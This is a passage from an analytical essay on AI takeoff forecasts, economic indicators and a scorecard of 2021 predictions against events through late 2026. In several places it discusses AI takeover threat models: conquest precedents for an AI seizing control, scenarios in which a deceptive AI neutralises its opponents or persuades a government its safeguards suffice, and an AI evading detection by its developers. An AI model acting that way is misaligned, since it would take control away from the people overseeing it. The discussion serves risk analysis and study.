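- Persuasion tools damage public reasoning so badly that people can no longer solve the problems AI creates.
- Someone uses AI to cause a global catastrophe. Dozens of actors could already cause one, he wrote, while none could speed up the world economy.
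- Research tools improve so fast that by the time one generation has raised growth, a later one can already end human control.

He argues that with so many scenarios, at least one is more likely to happen before growth speeds up. That is true, but he didn't compile a similar list of ways growth could come first, so we can't judge the odds from the length of his list. Some of the scenarios are also more plausible than others. AI companies already use their best models internally before selling them, which is a mild form of hoarding. The persuasion scenario requires AI to become far better than people at changing minds, which Narayanan and Kapoor predict won't happen.

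### Europe before 1700

Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth in world output picked up noticeably around 1850. Yet by 1700 European states already ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships and forts dominated the oceans. He thinks non-Western peoples had by then passed a point of no return, while world output still seemed to be following its earlier trend. Christiano had compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At that speed, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would take between 18 months and 15 years.

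Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three conquests by small European forces. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. When he took the Aztec capital in 1521, at least 80,000 local warriors were fighting on his side. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. Kokotajlo attributes these successes to somewhat better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy, and infers that an AI wouldn't need godlike weapons to take over.

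One commenter replied that Europeans had conquered the Americas because of disease. Smallpox killed between 60% and 90% of the Inca population within a few years. In Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, Europeans could not conquer most societies until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos, but he changed his mind after reading three long histories. Afonso is his best counterexample, since neither plague nor civil war helped the Portuguese. However, Afonso only wanted to hold ports, a much smaller goal than ruling the empires behind them.

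The date of 1700 is also doubtful outside the Americas. Europeans controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800, counting their former colonies. By 1914 they had conquered 84% of the globe, according to Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* They therefore took more than half of that territory after industrialisation had begun. J. C. Sharman argues that the Ottomans threatened Europe more than Europe threatened Asia until the eighteenth century, according to the Asian Review of Books' review of his *Empires of the Weak*. He also notes that the Omanis captured Mombasa from the Portuguese in 1698. People in Mexico had probably passed a point of no return by 1700, but people in China or most of Africa may not have.

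World output may also have been the wrong place to look for faster growth. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% between 1500 and 1700. Even the lower rate was fast by ancient standards, because 6,000 years of it would multiply a population more than 4,000 times. Someone who followed Britain instead of the world could therefore have seen growth speed up by 1700. When a reader raised figures like these, Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought. He also wrote that Christiano had an objection to the precedent, which Kokotajlo took seriously.

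The Aztec precedent still offers a narrower lesson, that a small group can gain decisive power over a large society before world output reacts. But the Aztecs could tell that something had happened to them, so the precedent supports Kokotajlo's case against GDP much better than it supports the idea that people might lose control while the world still looks ordinary.

### Could shorter product cycles put growth first?

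Christiano discussed the essay with Kokotajlo and still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return. He argued that companies will develop AI products far faster than earlier kinds of product, so they could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. Kokotajlo found Christiano's examples helpful but didn't change his mind.

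Shorter product cycles would reduce only part of g, because customers would still have to reorganise and regulators would still have to give permission. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. If these estimates are about right, growth is likely to come first only if several years pass before AI can threaten human control.

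Faster development also brings the next, more dangerous system sooner. Christiano's argument therefore works only if AI speeds up deployment more than it speeds up AI research. So far, the evidence from programmers and from Anthropic suggests that AI speeds up research more.

### A slow takeoff without GDP

Kokotajlo proposed a different definition of a slow takeoff. It concerns what he called the crucial period, the run-up to the first major point of no return, and takeoff is slower the more fully that period meets five conditions:

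- **Warning shots.** Smaller AI failures happen before any catastrophic one, and people can learn from them.
- **Variety among AI systems.** The important systems are not all adapted from the same trained model, so they are less likely to share one hidden flaw.
- **Awareness of risk.** Many more people are seriously worried about AI.
- **Many competing actors.** Progress is spread across many projects instead of a few.
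- **General upheaval.** Important events follow one another quickly, and new technologies have changed the strategic situation.

A commenter suggested adding foreseeability, meaning that nobody builds an AI with some transformative ability while most powerful people think such an AI is very unlikely within the next year. Kokotajlo liked the idea and thought it might belong with warning shots and risk awareness in a broader category about how surprised people are.

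Of Kokotajlo's conditions, only awareness and upheaval resemble visible disruption. People could be calm while many AI companies build very different systems, or terrified while a single project dominates. Kokotajlo gave no rule for combining the conditions when they conflict, and the end of the crucial period may be clear only in hindsight. He accepted this imprecision because he preferred a vague definition of what matters to an exact definition of something else.

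Two of his scenarios show how far this definition can diverge from the growth-based one.

| | The alarmed world | The expensive machine |
|---|---|---|
| Before the point of no return | Weaker AI is extremely profitable, several groups compete, and smaller failures have frightened everyone | A government and a leading technology company requisition all the major computing centres and build one human-level AI |
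| How people lose control | A deceptive AI neutralises its opponents within a short time | The AI neutralises its opponents, perhaps by persuading the government that its safeguards are good enough |
| What happens to output | Firms need years to deploy useful AI, so growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year | The AI is costly and restricted, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one |
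| Growth-based definition | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
| Kokotajlo's definition | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |

People in the alarmed world would have plenty of warning, but someone watching only economic output would see almost nothing until it was too late. The expensive machine produces the gradual growth that Christiano expects, but only after people have lost the chance to act on the warning.

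The expensive machine costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, or $20 million for a working year of 2,000 hours. Few jobs are worth that much. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that pace, the price would drop to $50 an hour in about two years. During that time, an AI could have a great deal of political influence without competing for ordinary jobs.

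### What GDP leaves out

GDP may not clearly show that AI is already changing the economy. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that reorganising around a major new technology may at first reduce output, productivity and employment. For example, a firm that spends a month teaching its staff new procedures still pays their full wages but has less to sell, so its measured productivity falls as it begins to adopt the technology seriously.

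When a technology's price falls sharply, its measured effect on growth can also depend heavily on which year's prices are used. According to *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, the textbook way to calculate real GDP is to value each year's goods at the prices of one fixed year. In an economy that always spends $99 on ordinary goods and $1 on AI, suppose the quantity of AI rises a thousandfold while its price falls to a thousandth, and nothing else changes. Output grows 11-fold at the old prices but 1% at the new prices. If statisticians keep updating the prices and link the results together, as American ones do, they get about 7%.

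Korinek and McKelvey (2026) applied this kind of adjustment to American AI in *Measuring the AI Economy*. Spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. After adjusting for better algorithms and the falling price of a given level of performance, they found that AI output had grown by more than 2,000% a year. Very little of this growth appears in official GDP, because statistical agencies adjust for quality far more cautiously, and because most AI services count as inputs to other products and so don't appear separately in the total.

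If all the measured improvement had passed into final goods, it would have added two percentage points to American growth in 2024 and four in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey treat those figures as an upper limit, because a better benchmark score may be worth little to a customer. They are concerned about what happens once AI can replace workers, and don't claim that the present error changes the headline figures much. Sellers of AI could then price it against wages instead of older AI, so prices might fall more slowly and growth that had been hidden might appear abruptly in the statistics. Central banks could have little warning before their data showed a transformed economy.

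Growth figures also leave out imported chips. Economists usually say AI has contributed little to American growth because companies import most of the equipment. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), Federal Reserve economists estimated that the AI build-out contributed 0.75 percentage points to growth in late 2025 before subtracting imports, and 0.14 points after.

Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) shows that this explanation is incomplete. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, pays foreign companies to make them, and sells them to server makers abroad. American data centres then import the servers. In Epoch's simplified example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000, and a data centre buys it inside a server for $50,000.

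| | What GDP should include | What GDP includes |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the American data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports of Nvidia's contribution | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Total | +$30,000 | $0 |

Nvidia's contribution is missing from American GDP because the chip reaches the server maker without entering the United States, and because no foreign buyer pays separately for the design. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the figures, told Epoch AI that customs documents don't record such transactions. Taiwan correctly leaves Nvidia's share out of its own GDP, so it is missing from gross world product too. Epoch estimates that recent American growth has been about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported, which is large compared with the 1.5% reported for the latest quarter. The gap could approach two percentage points by the end of 2028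 if Nvidia's income keeps growing at its current pace.

By September 2025, Goldman Sachs had already found a similar gap. It estimated that AI had added $160 billion to American output since 2022, but that official GDP had counted only $45 billion of this (Fortune, 2025).

National statistics also include a total of all incomes, which should equal GDP and does count Nvidia's profits. But this total has its own errors, and in early 2026 it was 0.9% lower than GDP. Correcting GDP could take years. Under international guidelines, countries should now record sales like Nvidia's as exports, but the American statistics agency took five years to adopt the previous guidelines.

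An error of 0.3 percentage points, or even two, could not hide growth of 9%, but it could hide the early stages of a smaller acceleration, when people would have the most time to respond. The error concerns the companies that supply AI, so correcting it would reveal little about whether hospitals, banks and factories had started to use AI productively.

### Earlier signs than GDP

Better indicators measure something that has to happen before output can rise, or that could threaten human control without raising output at all.

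| Indicator | Why it could change before GDP | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research done by AI | Better AI has to exist before other firms can adopt it | Companies hold most of the data and choose the definitions |
| Computing capacity and spending | Companies need chips and electricity before AI can do much work | Companies may build more than customers want |
| Work that people hand to AI instead of colleagues | Jobs change before the gains reach final products | The tasks may be trivial |
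| The price of AI compared with wages | Prices may stop falling so fast once AI can replace staff | A shortage of chips could have the same effect |
| Share prices of AI companies | Investors pay now for profits they expect later | Investors may be wrong, or may ignore risks to everyone else |
| AI incidents and officials' beliefs about AI | Neither depends on wide adoption | Companies may conceal incidents, and officials may keep their views private |

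The most direct measure of the software loop is the automation of AI research, which Epoch AI proposed a new way to track in June 2026. Computing capacity is easier for outsiders to observe. Korinek and McKelvey estimated it from electricity use and the characteristics of different chips, then checked the result against chip sales. They found almost no data on how companies divide computing power between customers and their own research, so they assumed an equal split. Better data on this split would be especially useful. Rising use by customers would point to the disrupted world that Christiano expects, while a shift towards internal research would suggest that progress inside the companies was outpacing progress elsewhere.

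Surveys can show adoption before it affects output. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American workers whether AI now does tasks they used to give to a colleague or contractor.

Kokotajlo considers share prices a much better measure than world output, but still not a great one. Investors can profit from an AI company right up to the point of no return, and they have no particular reason to sell before then. Incidents and the beliefs of people in power are more relevant than any price to the danger he has in mind. But even those would not reveal an AI that was successfully deceiving its developers. The developers could hope to discover the deception only by testing the AI itself.

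## How much disruption was visible by the end of 2026?

By the first week of December 2026, AI had visibly disrupted investment, the market for memory chips, cybersecurity and research mathematics. American employment and growth still looked fairly ordinary, although young people in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen behind their peers. Most of the detailed figures come from the United States.

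### Jobs

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because many people left the labour force. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year. Economists disagreed about whether this was good news, and two of them gave explanations that don't depend on AI. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought that nearly everyone who wanted a job had one, so employers had few people left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union saw little hiring, few layoffs, and pay rising more slowly (3%) than prices (3.7%).

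The monthly totals also vary too much to reveal a small effect. Payrolls fell by 156,000 in February and rose by 214,000 in March, according to *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026). In June, the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by about 11,000 jobs a month, after accounting for the jobs it creates. Even if that estimate is exactly right, the effect is too small to detect among swings that large.

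Layoff announcements are more informative, because companies often give a reason. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). These layoffs had almost stopped by October but resumed in November, when the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded more AI-related cuts than in any month since May.

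| Month in 2026 | All announced job cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Insurers and makers of consumer products had joined technology companies in citing AI as a reason for job cuts, according to the firm's Andy Challenger, quoted in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 21% of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

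Announced job cuts of all kinds were nevertheless 41% lower than in the same months of 2025, but more than half of the decline came from government. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) shows government cuts falling by 92%, to 23,794, while cuts by technology companies rose by 16%.

These counts can be too low or too high. They miss companies that freeze hiring or don't replace people who leave. They also include plans that may take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, announced in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. A company that needs to save money may prefer to tell investors that it is automating. Some firms also dismiss people to pay for AI, whether or not it can do their work, as Challenger pointed out in April.

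Payroll records give stronger evidence. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined the pay records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the economy. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

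The 19% fall is relative to employment of young people in less exposed occupations. If that employment had risen from 100 to 110, young people's employment in the exposed occupations would have fallen from 100 to about 89. The actual fall would then be about 11%, and growth in the less exposed occupations would explain the rest of the gap.

Critics objected as soon as the first version of the study appeared in August 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. The main rival explanation is that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just as technology companies were regretting how many people they had hired during the pandemic. The timing gives this some support. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, cites other American and British research finding that hiring of exposed young workers weakened from 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year, so any decline before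 then had another cause.

However, the effect of a shock in 2022 should fade, whereas the gap has widened steadily since August 2025. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues still found the decline after controlling for other economic shocks. The contrast between young and experienced workers is weaker evidence than it seems, because any hiring freeze hurts newcomers most. AI has probably contributed to the gap, but nobody has shown that AI caused all of it.

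Goldman's economists see a similar pattern, with weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Unemployment is now higher among young technology workers than among technology workers as a whole. Outside manufacturing, industries with higher AI adoption have slower job growth. The effects may also be spreading. In August, Goldman described them as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by late October, one of Goldman's memos included finance, telecommunications and administrative services among the affected industries.

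AI can change work considerably before anyone loses a job. In July, Epoch AI and Ipsos asked 1,106 employed Americans about ten common tasks. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, at 7.1%. But AI usually did only part of a task. Software design had the highest share of people who had handed all or most of the work to AI, at 10% of those who do it, and the figure was below 7% for every other task. Workers saved time on 53% of the tasks where AI did most of the work and on 37% of those where it only helped. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

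About a quarter of American workplaces used AI by late 2026. That was 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier. In computing and publishing, the share was above 60%.

The effect on American jobs was therefore small in total but serious for one group of workers. More than half of the listed technology companies that Goldman follows mentioned AI and labour together when discussing their third-quarter results. Later job losses may be harder to attribute to AI. Goldman expects AI to displace one worker in eleven, but it also finds that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, the largest job losses will come during a recession, which voters and politicians can blame instead of AI.

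### Output and incomes

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Axios reported in November, in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, that the government had revised the figure upwards because of consumer spending and business investment, which the AI build-out was boosting. But second-quarter growth was only 1.5%, according to the estimate Epoch AI used in August, and the two quarters average about 2.9%, an ordinary rate for the United States.

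Productivity growth also looked ordinary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, that output per hour had risen 2.1% in a year, a rate near the bottom of its range for the previous two years. If AI were already making most of the economy much more productive, that rate should have been climbing. The studies of programmers suggest that it wasn't because most of the extra code never became finished software that people used.

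Labour's share of income had changed more. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, in the *International Business Times*, put pay and benefits at 49.6% of national income in the third quarter and reported that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Workers received a smaller share of what they produced because prices rose faster than wages while output per hour went up.

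AI could lower labour's share of national income by replacing workers or weakening their bargaining position, but also by bringing enormous profits to a few suppliers without replacing anyone. Nvidia made about $120 billion before tax in the United States in the year to January 2026, and national income includes that money even though GDP misses most of it. Without that profit, labour's share would be roughly 0.2 percentage points higher, which is half the distance to 50%. So AI has probably helped bring labour's share to a record low, but the record is not evidence of mass automation.

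### Investment and prices

The disruption is easy to see in investment. Goldman estimates that companies around the world will spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2026. In the US national accounts, annual investment in AI hardware is $697 billion higher than in 2022, an increase equal to 2.1% of GDP. Epoch AI's narrower measure, which covers data centres, computing hardware and networking, doubled from 0.7% of GDP to 1.4% by early 2026.

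Much of the work AI has created is physical. Goldman estimates that construction employment connected to data centres has risen by 319,000 more since 2022 than wider trends in building would explain. That is more than its count of AI layoffs, but subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading, because the first is an estimate of jobs above a trend and the second is a count of announcements. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished, and a graphic designer laid off in New York can't easily take an electrician's job in Louisiana.

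AI data centres have made memory chips scarce for other buyers. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders and long-term supply agreements take up about half of the available capacity. It expects the average smartphone to cost 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, and phone shipments to fall by about 14%. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, and IDC forecasts about 180 million in 2027 (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December). AI may therefore make phones unaffordable for some people in poor countries, including people who have never used a chatbot.

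Electricity supplies are under more strain in some places than worldwide. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continues to surge, IEA finds*. The International Energy Agency expects them to use about 1,000 by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for three-quarters of the increase. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data centres than the grid can supply. Some of these will never open, so electricity may limit AI's growth before AI has much effect on most people's bills.

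Investors have bet heavily on AI's future. On 19 November, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record and ended the day valued at about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The shares fell below their offer price within a week and were about 45% above it by 4 December. Such swings show how little investors agree about the company's future profits.

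AI has clearly attracted a large amount of investment. Investors can hardly miss this, but shoppers may not know that it has made phones more expensive. So far, the investment has mainly produced computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading AI agent at once. The upper figure is about the size of the American labour force, though employers may not find work for that many agents.

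### Cyberattacks and cryptography

Criminals adopted AI agents faster than most employers did. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reports that the agency had seen faster, cheaper and more persistent attacks but no new kinds, and that it believed good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

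Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* links many of the breaches to AI, though intruders rarely leave proof of which tools they used. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

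On 2 December, the American National Security Agency urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to switch faster to standards designed to resist quantum computers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*. By the next day, Fortune was connecting the warning with Anthropic and Bitcoin. Anthropic and OpenAI then disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards were unaffected. Both companies will switch to those standards by mid-2027.

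*The Record* reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the *Financial Times* reported that the research did not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects online payments.

AI made these discoveries, and governments recognised their importance at once, but their size is hard to judge while the details are secret. They are the clearest case so far of a diffusion lag close to zero. A model that the public couldn't use changed how much people trusted software they already had, without any hospital or bank having to adopt anything. The defence is much slower, because every organisation that relies on the weak algorithms will have to replace them.

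### Mathematics

AI has disrupted research mathematics more than any other kind of knowledge work. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

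In a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, about 70% thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Three MIT researchers, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published the survey in October as *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October.

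STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received 1,665 submissions for its 2027 meeting, up from about 800 for each of the previous two. Its committee thinks AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Authors must now submit a video in which one of them explains the work.

Mathematics shows what happens when most causes of delay are absent. A computer can check a proof, no regulator has to approve it, and nobody needs to build a factory to use it. These advantages also limit what we can infer about other professions. Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI to do far better on tasks whose results are easy to verify, and proofs are among the easiest intellectual work to verify. The change within mathematics is large and its cause is well known, but the profession is so small that losing every job in it would not noticeably change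 the unemployment rate.

### Scoring the predictions of 2021

In their September 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's forecast would be wrong if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025. Christiano answered that it would be if this meant a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, but not if things only felt crazy, and that they would have to be careful about what "crazy" meant. Yudkowsky pictured people nervously and privately wondering whether he had been right, and Christiano replied with a more concrete list. The list is a fairly good test, although Christiano set no dates, so items that haven't happened yet still could.

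| What Christiano described | The record by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of billions of dollars spent at Google on automating AI research | More than $1 trillion of AI investment by all companies, only part of it for research | Not yet |
| A massive expansion of chip manufacturing | American investment in computing equipment nearly triple its 2023 level | Largely right |
| Input prices bid up "crazily" | A severe shortage of memory, with phones 29% dearer | Right for memory |
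| Massive speculative rises in the value of AI companies | Anthropic worth about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading | Right |
| A significant fraction of gross world product going into AI | Roughly 1% | Partly right |
| Revenues "probably in the trillions" | American AI output of about $250 billion in 2025 | Not yet |

Christiano's item about Google refers to one company's spending on automating research, so it can't be checked against total AI spending, which is now well above the figure he gave. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, some of it to serve customers. Google isn't in that group, but there is no public evidence that it spends hundreds of billions on automating research.

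The figure for AI output is Korinek and McKelvey's estimate, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026). It covers only the United States and isn't the same as revenue, but it is so far below $1 trillion that these differences don't matter. However, if AI output in dollars grew by 140% a year, as spending on AI computing has, it would reach $600 billion in 2026 and pass $1 trillion in 2027.

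Yudkowsky told Christiano that the whole list sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investment would rise that fast only if AI could earn huge profits without regulators stopping it, as Bitcoin had. When Christiano mentioned soaring valuations, Yudkowsky asked whether they would be higher than Tesla's or Bitcoin's, which were then each below $1 trillion. Anthropic alone has since been valued at more than $1 trillion. Christiano clearly forecast investment and valuations better than Yudkowsky did.

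Yudkowsky did better on growth. He mainly expected world output to keep growing by about 5% a year until the world ended abruptly. As Christiano pointed out, 5% was too high for an ordinary year, but output has stayed near its trend, as Yudkowsky expected. He also expected any sudden jump in earnings to come from a lightly regulated business, such as AI companions or coding tools like OpenAI's Codex. Programming did become one of the first occupations that AI changed.

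Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on. Christiano proposed that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, which he considered very likely. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard. He said that if it happened because AI had spread everywhere, he would be fairly comfortable agreeing that Christiano's forecast was coming true. But Yudkowsky could win the bet only after the world had ended, so they settled nothing that night and agreed to work out fairer terms later. World output has not yet grown by anything close to 10% in a year.

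One of Christiano's smaller predictions looked less likely by the end of 2026. In 2021, he thought Nvidia couldn't keep charging about ten times what its chips cost to make, because Google and others would catch up. Five years later, Nvidia's profits were far larger than those of any other American company that designs chips but doesn't manufacture them. He had expected the markup to shrink over "the coming years", so he may still be right, but investors who acted on his prediction in 2021 would have missed a very large rise in Nvidia's share price.

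Christiano offered the list to support his argument that heavy investment makes leaps like AlphaGo's unlikely. The events of late 2026 fit this argument well. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day and separately found weaknesses in cryptography. Because they keep reaching the same results at about the same time, neither is likely to be years ahead of the other.

### Scoring *AI 2027*

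The general description in the *AI 2027* chapter "Late 2026: AI Takes Some Jobs" was accurate. AI has started to take jobs and also to create them, and most people agree that it is important but disagree about how important. In the chapter, people earn a fortune by managing teams of AIs, but the job gains that economists can measure are on building sites.

| Prediction | The record | Score |
|---|---|---|
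| AI takes some jobs and creates others by late 2026 | 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI; 319,000 extra construction jobs | Right |
| Turmoil in the job market for junior programmers | Unemployment among young technology workers above the industry's average | Mostly right |
| A leading AI company worth $1 trillion by early 2026 | Anthropic above that level in November 2026 | Right about the size |
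| Annual data-centre spending of $400 billion by early 2026 | AI-related investment above $1 trillion in 2026, on a broader measure | Right or too low |
| Share prices up 30% during 2026 | The year has not ended | Open |
| A protest of 10,000 people against AI in Washington | Depends on a reliable crowd count | Open |

The second item is generous to the forecasters because "turmoil" is vague. The evidence shows that young people in technology are doing worse than their older colleagues, but not that the market for junior programmers has collapsed.

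These successes are weak evidence for the more dramatic part of the scenario, because someone who expected AI to spread slowly over decades could also have predicted some layoffs, worried graduates and a boom in data centres. The scenario departs from that view in 2027, when automated research takes over inside one company.

### Three readings of the same record

For people who expect a disrupted world, the evidence is arriving in a sensible order. Investment came first, then prices and security incidents, then trouble for the workers AI can most easily replace. Faster growth should be next, but time is short. For world output to double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029, it would have to grow by about 25% a year for three years after 2026, assuming it grows by 3% in 2026. Economic statistics show no sign of such growth yet, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman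 AI researcher in 2027.

Those who expect an ordinary-looking world can point to 4.0% unemployment and a growth rate that would have seemed normal in 2019. The weaknesses in cryptography also support their view, because the companies and the American government knew what the models could do before the public did. But Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to attract a trillion dollars a year before superintelligence. To explain why that spending doesn't count against him, he would have to argue that the decisive system will come from outside the main line of investment, or that the money will still have changed little when that system arrives, both of which he allowed for in 2021.

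Narayanan, Kapoor and others who see AI as a normal technology consider its slow spread through workplaces the important fact. After four years of chatbots, three-quarters of American workplaces don't use AI, and where people do use it, it usually does part of a task. They can also accept AI's results in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. They have the most trouble explaining evidence from inside the AI companies, where AI appears to be speeding up the research that produces better AI, though they would answer that people still choose the problems.

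Low unemployment, ordinary productivity growth and partial adoption are consistent with all three positions, so another year of the same would give very little reason to favor one over the others. The gap between young workers and their peers is also consistent with all three, because each allows for some displacement. The scale of investment is harder for Yudkowsky to explain than for Christiano, and an acceleration of research inside the labs is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain than for the other two.

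## Why do forecasters who see the same evidence still disagree?

Ten years ago, people who disagreed about the danger from AI often disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Some thought it was more than a century away, and others thought it might come within twenty years. Today even many people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe expect AGI within ten years. Ajeya Cotra suggests on Planned Obsolescence that the two sides still disagree mostly about timing, but now about when AI will transform the world. She suspects that many people who aren't worried expect AGI very soon but think the transformation will come much later.

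The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives her some support, since its experts disagreed mainly about AI's economic effects and much less about its date.

### Years of progress per year

In a thought experiment about 2028, Cotra measures takeoff in years of progress in physical technology, at the average pace of the last 20 years or so. For example, if batteries had usually stored 5% more energy per kilogram each year (an invented figure), a 63% improvement in one year would be ten years of progress. The three views she describes differ in how many years of progress each calendar year brings before and after mid-2028, when AI takes over the intellectual work in her scenario.

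| | Software-only loop | Loop that needs factories | No takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speeds up AI | Automated research inside data centres | Automated research plus automated production of chips and everything else AI runs on | Nothing dramatic |
| Physical technology before mid-2028 | Close to its usual pace | Already unusually fast | Close to its usual pace |
| Physical technology afterwards | Little change for some months, then centuries of progress within months or less | Faster and faster over several years | Modestly faster, or just fast enough to avoid a slowdown |

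She prefers this measure to a graph of AI's abilities because, on the software-only view, that graph would rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029 and hide how abrupt the change felt to people outside the AI companies.

The disagreement matters a lot because the value of a lead in AI depends on how fast physical technology advances. If a country is six months ahead and physical technology makes 1.5 years of progress per year, its lead amounts to nine months of weapons development. At ten years of progress per year it amounts to five years, and at 200 to a century. The benefit of slowing down also depends on this rate. Cotra thinks a delay might give people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with the technology of 2200. If there is no takeoff, the same delay only postpones modest improvements.

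Her measure covers invention but not use, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that laboratories will make ten years of progress each year and still expect hospitals and factories to take decades to benefit. Outsiders can still use the measure to test the view that the loop needs factories. That view will look doubtful if companies fully automate AI research while batteries, robots and chips are still improving at their usual pace.

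### What the probabilities refer to

In 2021, Christiano gave about a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, in which world output doubles within one year without first doubling over four years. He gave 10–20% to the more extreme world Yudkowsky imagines. Christiano had intended the four-year threshold to be more abrupt than any plausible historical precedent. When someone pointed out the exceptions AI Impacts had found around the beginning of farming, he accepted that he had been wrong, though he expected historians to revise those accelerations downwards.

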